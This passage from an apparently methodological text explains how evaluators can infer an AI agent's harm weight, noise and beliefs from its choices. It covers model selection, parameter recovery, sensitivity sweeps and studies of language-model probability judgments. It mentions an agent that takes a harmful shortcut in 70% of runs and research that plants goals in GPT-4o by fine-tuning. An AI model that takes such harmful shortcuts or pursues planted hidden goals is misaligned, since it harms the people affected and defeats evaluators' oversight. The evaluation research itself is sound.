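A real calculation would use many random records instead of three chosen by hand. Even so, the table shows that a model can become more flexible without gaining a parameter. If β can be negative, the model also fits an agent that takes the shortcut more often as the harm grows. A later version of the measure takes the ratio of the total distances instead of averaging the individual ratios, which would give 0.53 and 0.37.

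Restrictiveness also depends on how the made-up data is generated. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly changed their method of generating it, prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. An evaluator should therefore report which behaviours counted as conceivable before the test.

Einsiedler (2026) argues in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the parameter values researchers consider plausible are part of a theory too. She drew values from ranges based on earlier studies instead of fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility theory kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to outcomes worse than expected, kept only 3%, so almost all its success came from fitting. She also found that the formulas excluded little conceivable behaviour, and that the plausible ranges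 excluded most of what remained. An evaluator can likewise make the shortcut model more informative by committing to ranges for w, p and β before looking at the record.

### Held-out tests

Researchers often hold out data at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, which Fudenberg and colleagues use, they divide the data into ten parts, fit the model to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been tested on. This reveals overfitting in the model that has a separate rate for each of 100 scenarios, each run once.

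But a random split tests only whether a model can predict more data of the same kind. Suppose the record has 50 runs of each of 20 scenarios. A random split will probably put runs of every scenario in both the fitting set and the held-out set, so a model with a separate rate for each scenario will predict the held-out runs well. Holding out whole scenarios would reveal that this model can't predict anything about a twenty-first scenario.

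A random split also preserves accidental patterns in the held-out runs. If every scenario with a severe harm also includes an explicit prohibition, a model based on concern for victims and one based on respect for rules can predict those runs equally well. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs a scenario with a severe harm and no prohibition. Success in new settings matters more to evaluators than predictive accuracy in familiar ones. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) treats it as a separate property, portability, and expects economic models to be more portable than flexible machine-learning methods but to predict less well.

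Einsiedler also points out that a held-out test can't distinguish a theory that required the observed behaviour from one that would have fitted almost any other, because the researcher still uses data to choose the parameter values. This matters little for forecasting, but a great deal if the evaluator offers the successful prediction as evidence that the agent has a particular goal.

### Penalties for complexity

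Another approach is to subtract something from a model's fit for its flexibility. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) do this by counting parameters. If L is the largest likelihood the model can give the data, k the number of parameters and n the number of observations, then

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

and the model with the lower score wins. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, recommends minimum description length (MDL), which measures flexibility directly:

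MDL = −ln L + COMP

COMP is the logarithm of a sum over every record that could have occurred, where each record contributes the largest likelihood the model can give it. With two runs there are four possible records. A model with one adjustable shortcut rate can give a likelihood of 1 to the record with two shortcuts or the record with none, but at most 1/4 to each mixed record, so its sum is 2.5. The model that stores the outcomes in one number can give a likelihood of 1 to any of the four, so its sum is 4.

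The difference grows with the record. These are the scores for 100 runs with 70 shortcuts:

| Model with one parameter | AIC | BIC | MDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shortcut rate | 124.2 | 126.8 | 63.7 |
| One number storing every outcome | 2.0 | 4.6 | 69.3 |

AIC and BIC both select the model that only stores the record, while MDL selects the model with a single rate. The storage model's score of 69.3 is exactly the code length needed to list the outcomes one by one, so the model does not compress the record at all.

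### Parameter recovery and model recovery

An evaluator can find out how well these methods work on a particular test before using them on a real agent. One way is parameter recovery, which Borile and colleagues used on the bounded-confidence model. For the shortcut model, the steps are:

1. Choose true values, for example β = 2 and w·p = 0.576.
2. Simulate a record with the same design as the real test, such as 100 runs at each of three harm sizes.
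3. Fit the model to the simulated record, using the method planned for the real one.
4. Repeat this with many simulated records and other true values, and compare the estimates with the truth.

With the values above and harm sizes of 0, 1 and 2, about 95% of the estimates should fall between 1.5 and 2.5 for β, and between 0.49 and 0.67 for w·p. With ten runs at each harm size instead of 100, the ranges would be roughly three times as wide. An evaluator who tried to recover w and p separately would get different pairs depending on where the search started, and so would discover the identifiability problem before doing any real runs.

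In model recovery, the evaluator simulates records from two rival models, fits both to every record, and counts how often the selection method picks the model that produced the data. Cueva did this with two theories of how people value lotteries. Expected utility theory attributes caution to the diminishing value of extra money, while the dual theory attributes it to distorted probabilities. Each theory has two parameters. Cueva simulated 10,000 data sets from each theory, with noisy valuations of 50 lotteries in each data set.

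When the dual theory was true, every method chose it about 99% of the time or more. When expected utility was true, AIC and BIC chose it in only 48% of cases, cross-validation in 68% and MDL in 99%. The two parameters of expected utility partly duplicate each other, because both affect how sharply the value of money diminishes. The dual theory's parameters change different features of its curve, so it can fit noisy data generated by expected utility better than expected utility does. Cross-validation often failed to select expected utility for a related reason. Expected utility's parameters are only weakly identifiable, so their estimates varied from sample to sample and made its predictions unstable, which can cause the true model to lose a held-out test.

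When AIC selects the dual theory, the result is weak evidence for that theory, because AIC selects it over 99% of the time when it is true but also about 52% of the time when it is false. AIC almost never selects expected utility when the dual theory is true, so a result favouring expected utility is strong evidence for it.

Parameter recovery can't show that a real agent belongs to either family of models. The simulated data come from the evaluator's own formulas, so the model that generated them is always among the candidates. For example, an evaluator of Mythos 5 who left momentum out of the shortcut model could still recover β and w·p accurately from simulated records. It also helps to compare records simulated from the fitted model with the real record. Without momentum, the simulated attacks would start and stop much more often than the real ones.

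### Preferences planted by training

Researchers can get closer to a real case by training a language model to have a known preference and checking whether a method detects it. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of $100 instead of a certain $50. For a second version, the safer option was always right. The questions never contained words such as "risk".

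They then asked the models to describe their own attitude to risk in one word. The cautious version always answered "cautious", and the risk-seeking one most often answered "bold", followed by "aggressive" and "reckless". The original GPT-4o most often answered "balanced". An open model, Llama-3.1-70B, showed the same pattern. In a separate experiment, the researchers planted a goal by training GPT-4o on conversations in which it steered the user towards saying a secret word, and found that models could also report goals of this kind.

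These experiments test self-description, not the fitting of preferences to choices. To test a fitted model, an evaluator would offer the trained network new gambles, estimate its attitude to risk from its choices, and compare the estimate with the attitude it was trained to have. "Always take the riskier option" is a poor target for this because it specifies no strength of preference to recover, and if every choice goes the same way, the best-fitting sensitivity to risk is infinite. A graded preference would be a better target, such as accepting a gamble only when its average payout is at least 80% of the sure amount.

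Training may also teach a model something other than what the researchers intended. When Betley and colleagues asked the risk-seeking model about other people, such as "my friend Lucy", it tended to describe them as risk-seeking too, though less strongly. This effect almost disappeared when they added training examples in which other people made the choices that the original GPT-4o would have predicted. Without the questions about other people, the researchers could easily have mistaken a general change in how the model described people for a preference of its own.

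If a method can't recover a preference that researchers planted, we shouldn't trust it to recover a natural one. Success is weaker evidence that the method works on natural preferences, because researchers choose planted preferences to be simple and consistent. Any concern that Mythos 5 has for victims came from long and varied training, and may not act like a single weight.

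## Sweeping parameters over their admissible ranges

An evaluator who can't determine w, p or β may still reach a conclusion that holds for every defensible value of them. A sensitivity sweep is a way to check whether a conclusion holds across those values.

A sweep of an agent-based model usually varies the parameters and records how the simulated outcome changes. *An Exploration of Drivers of Opinion Dynamics*, by Weinans, Steinmann and colleagues, does this with a model based partly on Zaller's idea that people's stable values dispose them to accept or reject arguments. The model's 100 agents end up in consensus, in separate camps, or with all opinions still in circulation. An agent always adopts a new opinion that fits better with its neighbours' opinions, and adopts one that fits worse by ΔI with probability e^(−ΔI/T). The parameter T therefore measures noise, much as 1/β does in the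 shortcut model. Across 10,000 combinations of parameter values, T had the most influence on all three outcomes. When the team varied T alone, separate camps were most likely at low values, consensus was most common at T = 0.5, and mixed opinions prevailed above that.

A standard sweep varies the parameters to see which outcomes persist. An evaluator has already observed the outcome, in this case a 70% shortcut rate, so they treat each combination of parameter values as a possible explanation and discard those that would not have produced the observed behaviour.

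### The procedure

Suppose 8,000 runs put the shortcut rate between 69% and 71%, with g and h both set to 1, and the evaluator has good separate evidence that p is 0.95. The sweep then has five steps:

1. State the conclusion at issue precisely enough that it is true or false for any combination of values. Here it is that the agent gives harm a positive weight (w > 0).
2. Set a range for each uncertain parameter and give the reasons for it. Here β runs from 0.5 to 2 and w from −2 to 2, where a negative w means that harm attracts the agent.
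3. Sample combinations of values from these ranges.
4. Calculate the shortcut rate for each combination, and keep those that reproduce the data within the tolerance, here 69% to 71%.
5. Report how the conclusion varies over the combinations kept.

If the evaluator sampled 10,000 combinations at random, about 230 would remain after step 4. They would lie in a narrow band around the values in this table:

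| β | w that gives a 70% rate | Predicted rate if the gain doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.73 | 79.4% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 86.4% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 94.5% |

Even the sign of the harm weight w is undetermined, because it depends on β. At β = 0.5, an agent indifferent to harm would take the shortcut in only 62% of runs, so the model can reach 70% only if harm attracts the agent. At β = 2, an indifferent agent would take it in 88% of runs, so harm must deter the agent. The sign changes at β = 0.85. Since p affects the size of w but not its sign, better evidence about the agent's beliefs would not settle the sign.

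Doubling the gain helps because it raises the log-odds of the shortcut by exactly β. If the shortcut rate rises to 86.4%, the log-odds have risen from 0.85 to 1.85, so β is 1 and w is 0.16. This settles the sign of w if the evaluator has enough runs. With 100 runs of each test, w could still have either sign. The evaluator would need roughly 4,500 of each to exclude zero, and 8,000 of each would put w between about 0.05 and 0.27.

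The result also assumes that the agent values the doubled gain twice as much as the original. If the agent valued it more than about 2.2 times as much, the same 86.4% would imply a β below 0.85 and a negative w, so the sweep should also vary this ratio. Doubling the harm instead avoids the need for this assumption. If the shortcut becomes rarer as the harm grows, w is positive for every positive β and p, however the agent scales the harm. With the values above, the rate would fall from 70% to 67%, and about 1,500 runs of each test would be enough to detect the change.

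### Choosing which combinations to try

The simplest way to sample is to vary one parameter at a time and hold the others at a baseline. Starting from β = 1 and w = 0.16, an evaluator who varied only w would keep values from 0.11 to 0.21, and one who varied only β would keep values from 0.94 to 1.06. Both parameters would seem tightly constrained. Varying them together gives values of w from −0.83 to 0.63, because a change in one parameter can then offset a change in the other.

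In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) give this failure to detect interactions as a reason to prefer global methods, which vary all the parameters together. In *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) cite a survey of two journals that found no serious sensitivity analysis in more than three-quarters of the papers from 2009 and 2010. They themselves found that most agent-based modellers who did carry out a sensitivity analysis varied only one parameter at a time.

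A grid tests every combination of the chosen values, so it reveals interactions between parameters, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Latin hypercube sampling needs fewer points. To draw 50 points, the modeller divides each parameter's range into 50 equal slices and arranges the points so that every slice of every range contains exactly one. Each parameter then takes 50 different values, however many parameters there are. The points may still miss a small region that fits the data, so modellers often sample in several rounds.

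O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, used this approach on a simulation of COVID-19 in the Seattle area. History matching is a sweep with fixed data, in which the modeller rules out parameter values that disagree too strongly with what happened. The team measured the disagreement as follows:

implausibility = |observed − predicted| / √(total variance of the uncertainties)

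They discarded any combination that scored above 3 on any outcome they compared, such as deaths by a given date. A common justification for this cutoff is that at least 95% of any distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

The simulation took about 30 seconds per run. O'Gara and colleagues began with 50 combinations from a Latin hypercube, ran each 25 times, and trained an emulator, which is a fast statistical approximation of the simulation. They used it to check 2,560,000 combinations of four parameters, which would have taken almost two and a half years with the simulation. The first round left 184,974 combinations. After three more rounds, with more data and stricter cutoffs, 21,114 remained, or 0.82% of the original set. The whole analysis took 5,300 simulation runs, compared with more than 100,000 in an earlier calibration.

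The 0.82% depends partly on the assumption that the simulation had no systematic error. O'Gara and colleagues point out that allowing for such error would have ruled out fewer combinations. The same applies to the shortcut model, which surely leaves something out. A tolerance based only on sampling error makes no allowance for error in the formula, so it can eliminate a roughly correct explanation. An evaluator of the shortcut model doesn't need an emulator, because a computer can evaluate the formula millions of times in a second. Running the AI system takes much more computation, but a sweep with fixed data requires no more runs.

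A sweep over numbers alone may miss the assumption that matters most. Borgonovo and colleagues analysed a well-known simulation of decision-making in organisations and found that its most influential element was non-numerical. They would advise varying the shortcut model's formula as well. With β at 1, adding a momentum term of 0.5 to the log-odds raises the weight that gives a 70% rate from 0.16 to 0.69.

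### Finding which parameter matters

When a conclusion varies over the combinations kept, the evaluator will want to know which parameter to measure next. Sobol indices divide up the variation. The index for a parameter X is

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

where Y is the quantity of interest. To calculate the numerator, the modeller fixes X, averages Y over the other parameters, and measures how much this average varies as X changes. An index of 1 means that X alone accounts for all the variation in Y.

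Suppose Y is the value of w that gives a 70% rate, and the evaluator considers two equally likely values each for β and p:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| β = 2 | 1.15 | 0.58 |

The average of w is −1.04 in the top row and 0.86 in the bottom row, and S for β is 0.90. The column averages are −0.12 and −0.06, so S for p is only about 0.001. Halving p doubles the size of w in both rows, but w is negative in the top row and positive in the bottom row, so the effects almost cancel in the average. This interaction between p and β accounts for the remaining 0.10. Modellers therefore also calculate a total index, which includes a parameter's interactions, and for p it is 0.10. The index for β is still much larger, so the evaluator should measure β first.

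This calculation works because β and p vary independently and the evaluator solves for w. The combinations kept in the earlier sweep don't meet that condition, because β and w rise together.

The standard method starts with two independent samples of N parameter combinations. For each of the k parameters, the modeller builds one more sample by replacing that parameter's values in one sample with those from the other. This takes N(k + 2) evaluations in total, or 12,000 for ten parameters with N = 1,000. Reliable indices may require a larger N. Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, mention a study that needed N = 12,000 to estimate the indices accurately, although less than 2,000 was enough to rank the most important parameters. They advise against any fixed rule for N.

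In 2016, modellers compared three methods on an agent-based model with 15 parameters, in which agents on a grid harvest food, breed and die:

| Method | Runs | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 1,650 | For 11 parameters, the population died out beyond some value |
| Regression on the parameters | 5,000 | A linear formula explained less than half the variance, and one with 606 coefficients explained 70% |
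| Sobol indices | 17,000 | Parameters acting alone explained 46% of the variance, so interactions explained the rest |

The Sobol estimates were imprecise, and a few extreme results strongly affected them. They also did not show where the population collapsed. Varying one factor at a time did show this, and it required the least computation. The modellers therefore recommended starting with that method and following it with a global one.

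That advice is better suited to understanding how a simulation works than to evaluating an AI system. Varying one factor at a time misses compensating changes between parameters, which are the rival explanations an evaluator is looking for. But varying β alone while solving for w is a quick way to find tipping points such as β = 0.85.

### Profile likelihood and sloppy models

Profile likelihood is a more direct way to find compensating changes. The evaluator fixes one parameter at each of several values, refits all the others each time, and records the maximum likelihood. In the shortcut model with p = 0.95, refitting gives β = 0.57 when w is fixed at −0.5 and β = 1.61 when w is fixed at 0.5. Both pairs predict exactly 70%, so the profile for w is flat.

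Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2012), in *Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology*, distinguish three shapes of likelihood profile. A completely flat profile means the parameter is structurally unidentifiable. A profile with a peak that levels off on one or both sides means the parameter is practically unidentifiable, because the data don't bound its value on those sides. If the profile falls quickly towards zero on both sides, the parameter is identifiable, and its 95% confidence interval contains the values whose likelihood is at least about 15% of the maximum.

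As w changes, the refitted β changes so that β(1 − 0.95w) stays at 0.85, and the data determine only this combination. *Determining Structurally Identifiable Parameter Combinations Using Subset Profiling* (2013) describes this way of tracing identifiable combinations, but warns that the results can be noisy or arbitrary when the refitted parameters can themselves take a range of values, as they could here if p were also free.

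Admissible ranges limit how far a flat profile extends. If β must lie between 0.5 and 2, the profile for w is flat from −0.73 to 0.61 and falls on either side. The range for β sets these endpoints, not the agent's behaviour, so an evaluator who reports them as a confidence interval should say so.

In many models the likelihood is nearly flat in most directions, though not completely flat in any. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues call such models sloppy in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*. Changing some combinations of parameters, the stiff ones, quickly worsens the fit, while changing others hardly affects it. They examined 17 models of biological systems and found that all were sloppy. In all but one, the loosest combination could vary at least about a thousand times as far as the stiffest for the same loss of fit.

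One of these models, of how cells respond to growth factors, had 48 parameters, which an earlier team had fitted to 68 data points. The 95% confidence interval for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still made precise predictions about the effects of intervening in the cells, and experiments confirmed some of them. Gutenkunst and colleagues conclude that modellers should focus on predictions instead of parameters. They also found that measuring parameters directly is an inefficient way to improve predictions, because a single imprecise value can ruin the predictions.

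This advice is useful for forecasting, but it has two limits for an evaluator. First, whether an agent cares about harm is a question about a parameter, and a good forecast may not answer it. Second, the predictions are precise only for behaviour that depends on the stiff combinations. Suppose the evaluator runs the shortcut test 8,000 times with a harm of 1 and 8,000 times with a harm of 1.1. In principle this identifies β, but if the true value is 1, the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7. The fitted model would predict the rate at a harm of 1.05 to within a percentage point, but its prediction at a harm of 5 could be anywhere from 8% to 95%.

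### Sweeps and Bayesian posteriors

Many researchers would use Bayesian inference for this problem, including to infer the rewards of language models. The evaluator starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each combination of parameter values, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior. The posterior can give more weight to values that other evidence supports, whereas a sweep counts a barely defensible value as much as a likely one.

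The danger is that the posterior looks equally informative when the data have contributed nothing. Suppose the evaluator has unlimited runs of the original test, knows that p is 0.95, and considers all values of w between −2 and 2 equally likely. The probability that w is positive then depends on the prior for β:

| Prior for β | Posterior probability that w > 0 |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 2 | 62% |
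| Spread evenly over log β, from 0.5 to 2 | 45% |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 5 | 77% |

Every row uses the same data, but an evaluator who reported only the 77% would seem to have found moderate evidence that the agent dislikes harm. The share of combinations kept in a sweep has the same defect, because it depends on how the evaluator sampled the ranges. It is safer to report whether the conclusion holds for every combination kept and, if not, where it fails.

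Raue and colleagues encountered this problem in a model of how cells take up the hormone erythropoietin. Profiles showed that only three of the nine parameters were identifiable. To make Bayesian sampling possible, the team restricted each parameter to values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵. The best-fitting value for the rate at which cells absorb receptors without the hormone was about 0.016, but most of the posterior samples were above 1. Those higher values fitted less well, but they filled so much of the range that together they had more posterior probability than the values near the best fit. When the team added new measurements, all nine parameters became identifiable, and the posterior for this rate moved close to the original best fit. The original best fit may not be as accurate in other cases, but the artificial limits had clearly affected the first posterior.

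Bayesian inference returns a posterior even when no parameter values fit, as Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*. A sweep with a fixed tolerance can rule out every value, and the evaluator then knows that the formula, the ranges or the tolerance must be wrong. Iskauskas and colleagues add that a value may remain in a sweep either because it fits well or because the uncertainties are large, so they call the remaining values "non-implausible" instead of good.

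### Where admissible ranges could come from

An admissible range needs support from something other than the model's fit to the data. Newman and colleagues found the choice of ranges "particularly critical" for every method they compared, and they chose the ranges with specialists in rivers, soils and crops. Evaluators of AI systems have no comparable body of measurements, but they do have some starting points.

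A few limits follow from definitions, such as p lying between 0 and 1. Excluding negative values of β, however, is an assumption, and the evaluator should list it as one.

To narrow the range for β, the evaluator could offer the agent harmless choices in which one option is better by one unit of gain. If β is between 0.5 and 2, the agent will choose the better option between 62% and 88% of the time. If the agent did so in 71% to 75% of cases, β would lie between about 0.9 and 1.1, and w would be positive throughout that range. But this inference assumes that the agent is equally noisy when harm is at stake. An agent that reasons for longer about serious decisions might not be, so the evaluator should test several kinds of choice and use a range that covers all the results.

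A range for p could come from the agent's answers or from other choices that depend on the same belief. The investigations of Mythos 5 suggest the range should be wide, because the model's answers changed with the wording of the question and didn't always match its actions.

The range for w is the hardest to justify, because w is often what the conclusion is about. Evaluators who allowed only positive values would be assuming the answer. Einsiedler used earlier studies of people to set plausible ranges, and evaluators could use values fitted to earlier AI models. However, a new model may be quite unlike the last one, as Opus 5 was unlike Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated scenarios.

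An evaluator can also defeat the method by choosing a range that produces the conclusion they want. Every explanation that gives a 70% rate has a positive w if β is between 0.9 and 2, but a negative w if β is between 0.5 and 0.8. Two evaluators could therefore publish opposite conclusions from the same record, each with a sweep that seems to show the result is robust. A developer who wanted to avoid the conclusion that its model is indifferent to harm could also widen the ranges until no conclusion held across all of them.

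Writing down the ranges and the tolerance before looking at the record makes this harder. Evaluators may still have good reasons to revise them. Newman and colleagues treat sensitivity analysis as iterative, and their specialists reconsidered which parameters to study after seeing the first results. An evaluator who revises the ranges after seeing results should also report what the original ranges gave.

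It also helps to report the parameter value at which the conclusion changes. In the shortcut model, w is positive if β is above 0.85, that is, if the agent would take an equally rewarding but harmless option more than 70% of the time. A reader who disagrees with the evaluator's range for β can then see whether the disagreement affects the conclusion, and can settle it by testing how often the agent takes the harmless option.

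## Fitting a degree of belief to a language model's answers

To defend a range for p, an evaluator needs to measure what a system believes without guessing what it wants. One way is to infer a degree of belief from some of a language model's answers and use it to predict the others, as Smolin and Wilder do.

### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players are secretly werewolves, and considers whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads the materials of a social-science experiment and considers which of two conditions produced the higher average response.

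Each domain has 500 cases, with 16 prompts for each case. Three prompts ask how likely the event is, and the answer is a number, a range of probabilities or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 ask for a decision and also state when "yes" is the right answer, using three framings of the same rule:

| Framing | Example for kidney disease |
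|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

An agent that maximises expected value would switch from "no" to "yes" at the same point in all three framings, because a 20% chance of gaining 4 balances an 80% chance of losing 1. The remaining prompts repeat the framings for thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

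### Why the formula needs restrictions

In Smolin and Wilder's formula, each case has one latent number z, the degree to which the language model believes that the event is true. It corresponds to p in the shortcut model. The probability of a "yes" is

logit P(a = 1) = α + β·logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(x) means the log-odds of x. Each prompt has its own α and β, and β is the choice sensitivity. The two answers are equally likely when logit(z) = −α/β, and this value of z is the prompt's decision threshold. If α = 2.77 and β = 2, the threshold is 20%, and the language model screens 75% of the time at z = 0.3 and 16% of the time at z = 0.1. For the prompt that asks for a number, the formula assumes that the answers scatter around z itself.

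The formula treats the 16 answers as independent given z, so anything they have in common must come from z. This makes the claim of a single belief testable. If a language model answered each prompt from a different belief, its estimate of the probability would be little help in predicting whether it would accept a bet.

The number that the language model states fixes the scale of z, which is not structurally identifiable from the decisions alone. If we replace logit(z) with 2·logit(z) + 1 throughout, we can adjust α and β so that every predicted decision stays the same, but the 20% threshold becomes 15%. The stated number also fixes the direction of z, which could otherwise just as well measure the belief that the patient is healthy.

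Without the requirements of a positive β and a straight line in log-odds, a single z could encode any behaviour, as it did under the doubling rule. A held-out test would detect this, but a curve that rose and fell several times might still predict well, and a higher z would then no longer mean a stronger belief.

Under these restrictions, raising z would switch the 13 decisions from "no" to "yes" in a fixed order if every decision had a perfectly sharp threshold. Only 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns of answers could then occur. Noise makes the other patterns possible, but most of them remain unlikely.

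### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula separately for each language model and domain, and tested it on the 20% of cases they had set aside. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main measure was concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Random guessing would score 0.5.

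The most capable language models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Less capable ones scored much lower, so the formula doesn't fit just any set of answers.

A stricter test used the same α and β for all 12 decisions with a stated rule:

logit P(a = 1) = α + β(logit(z) − logit(τ))

Here τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. The researchers fitted this version on two framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then held out a framing and a domain together. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate even when both were new. Accuracy fell considerably for weaker models, so predicting their behaviour required examples from the same setting.

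Smolin and Wilder tried making the formula more flexible by adding a second latent number for each case and, separately, by letting the lines bend as long as they kept rising. Neither change detectably improved the predictions. This supports the idea of a single belief, but all 16 prompts about a case concern the same event, so there was little variation for a second number to account for.

The design also measures some beliefs better than others. No stated threshold is above 33.3%, so a language model that followed its instructions exactly would give the same 12 answers at z = 0.5 as at z = 0.9. The evaluator would have to use the likelihood answers and the plain decision to tell those beliefs apart.

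For the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that the other answers together provided. An evaluator of such a model can therefore get most of the method's benefit by asking one question. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other answers.

### Framing effects in weaker models

A language model's stated probability can predict its decisions well even if the model doesn't act at the threshold given in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder compared the threshold in each prompt with the threshold they estimated from the model's behaviour. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the stated thresholds closely, the mid-sized Qwen3 32B less closely, and Gemma 3 4B least closely. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent rule.

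Suppose a language model puts the chance of disease at 25%. It screens the patient under the 20% rule but declines the equivalent bet because it accepts such bets only above 40%. Both decisions could depend on the same z and differ only in their thresholds, even though they look contradictory. Smolin and Wilder therefore argue that less capable models can also have degrees of belief, though these need not be probabilities. They add that risk aversion could explain the higher threshold for bets.

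This is a reasonable defence of the single belief, but it makes individual choices less informative. An evaluator who took the declined bet at face value would conclude that z was below 20%. To avoid this mistake, the evaluator needs enough cases to estimate the threshold for bets.

### The belief of a model and the belief of one running instance

A language model can run as many instances at once, all with the same fixed weights but each with different text in its context. They share what the model learned in training, but they may read different evidence or reason differently about the same evidence. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether z describes the model or one of its instances.

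Smolin and Wilder investigated this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about the event, without asking it to commit to a number. They then continued from each piece five times and asked for a probability. About half of the variation among the 25 answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. For example, if a model's answers about one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, differences between the pieces of reasoning would contribute about 7 points, and randomness after the reasoning another 7. (The squares of the two add up to the square of the total.)

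The figure of one half leaves out the differences between cases, which the evidence in the prompt explains. It is also a ratio, so it doesn't measure how far beliefs moved. A language model whose answers barely varied could have the same ratio as one whose answers varied widely.

A second experiment tested whether the differences between instances affected decisions. For each case, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning, and answers to all 16 prompts after each one. One instance's likelihood answers still helped to predict the decisions of another instance that had reasoned separately about the same case, and decisions also helped to predict likelihood answers. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning.

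*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities language models give in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the possibilities add up to one. Within a single dialogue, stronger models mostly kept to these rules, perhaps partly because they could see their earlier answers and match them.

For the agent that took the shortcut, the relevant p is that of the instance about to act. A fresh copy given only the original task would help estimate what the model tends to believe, but hundreds of steps of reasoning may have changed the agent's own belief. Resampling from just before the action is better because every sample shares the agent's earlier reasoning.

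### Probabilities that break the rules

Other research has found that the probabilities language models give are incoherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather. For any events A and B, the probability of A plus the probability of B without A must equal the probability that at least one occurs. The models' answers broke such rules in much the same way as people's do, though the larger models broke them less.

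Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a model with coherent beliefs could give these answers if it shifted each report towards one half. Suppose a model's beliefs about the three events are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the first two add up to the third, and it reports 0.05 plus nine-tenths of each belief. The reports are then 0.32, 0.23 and 0.50, and the first two add up to 0.55 instead of 0.50. The reports still rise with the beliefs, so a method like Smolin and Wilder's could still predict behaviour from them.

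Recent models can be much more coherent. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether a model's direct estimate agrees with one calculated from its other answers. For example, a model might estimate that a news source has a 70% chance of being careful, and that its claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. Its direct estimate that the claim is true should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. Across 90 problems, the direct and calculated estimates differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

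Five other models were less coherent on average, for different reasons. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large average discrepancies, but when Potash reworded the questions, GLM's mostly scattered around zero while Gemini's tended to persist. Averaging several answers would therefore help with GLM but not much with Gemini. In all seven models, answers with larger discrepancies tended to be less accurate, so an evaluator who doesn't know the right answer can still treat a large discrepancy as a warning.

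Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, studied how language models revise their probabilities when they receive evidence. Some ways of getting a model to use the evidence produced nearly the revision that Bayes' rule requires, while others produced something closer to a learned rule of thumb. Yet the rules of thumb often performed better. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately, so applying Bayes' rule to them exactly carries the errors forward.

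None of this directly contradicts Smolin and Wilder, who tested whether answers about one event agree with each other. A model could have a stable degree of belief about each of three events even though the three numbers don't add up. But the incoherence matters to an evaluator who calculates p from other probabilities. For example, the chance that a network is real, multiplied by the chance that an attack on a real network would hurt someone, may not equal the degree of belief in harm that governs the agent's choice, so it is safer to measure that belief directly.

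### When actions reveal more than the stated belief

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to contradicting the idea that a stated probability captures a model's belief. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, for a decision to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about whether a patient had the condition, then among patients given the same probability, the decision would give no further clue about who had it.

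The decisions provided further clues about the true condition in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical datasets. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but in some combinations it gave no practical improvement.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They found clear support in nine combinations, a clear violation in one, and results compatible with a weaker version of this property in the other six. Neither test requires the researcher to know the model's preferences; both assume only that those preferences depend on the model's action and the true condition, not separately on the details of the case.

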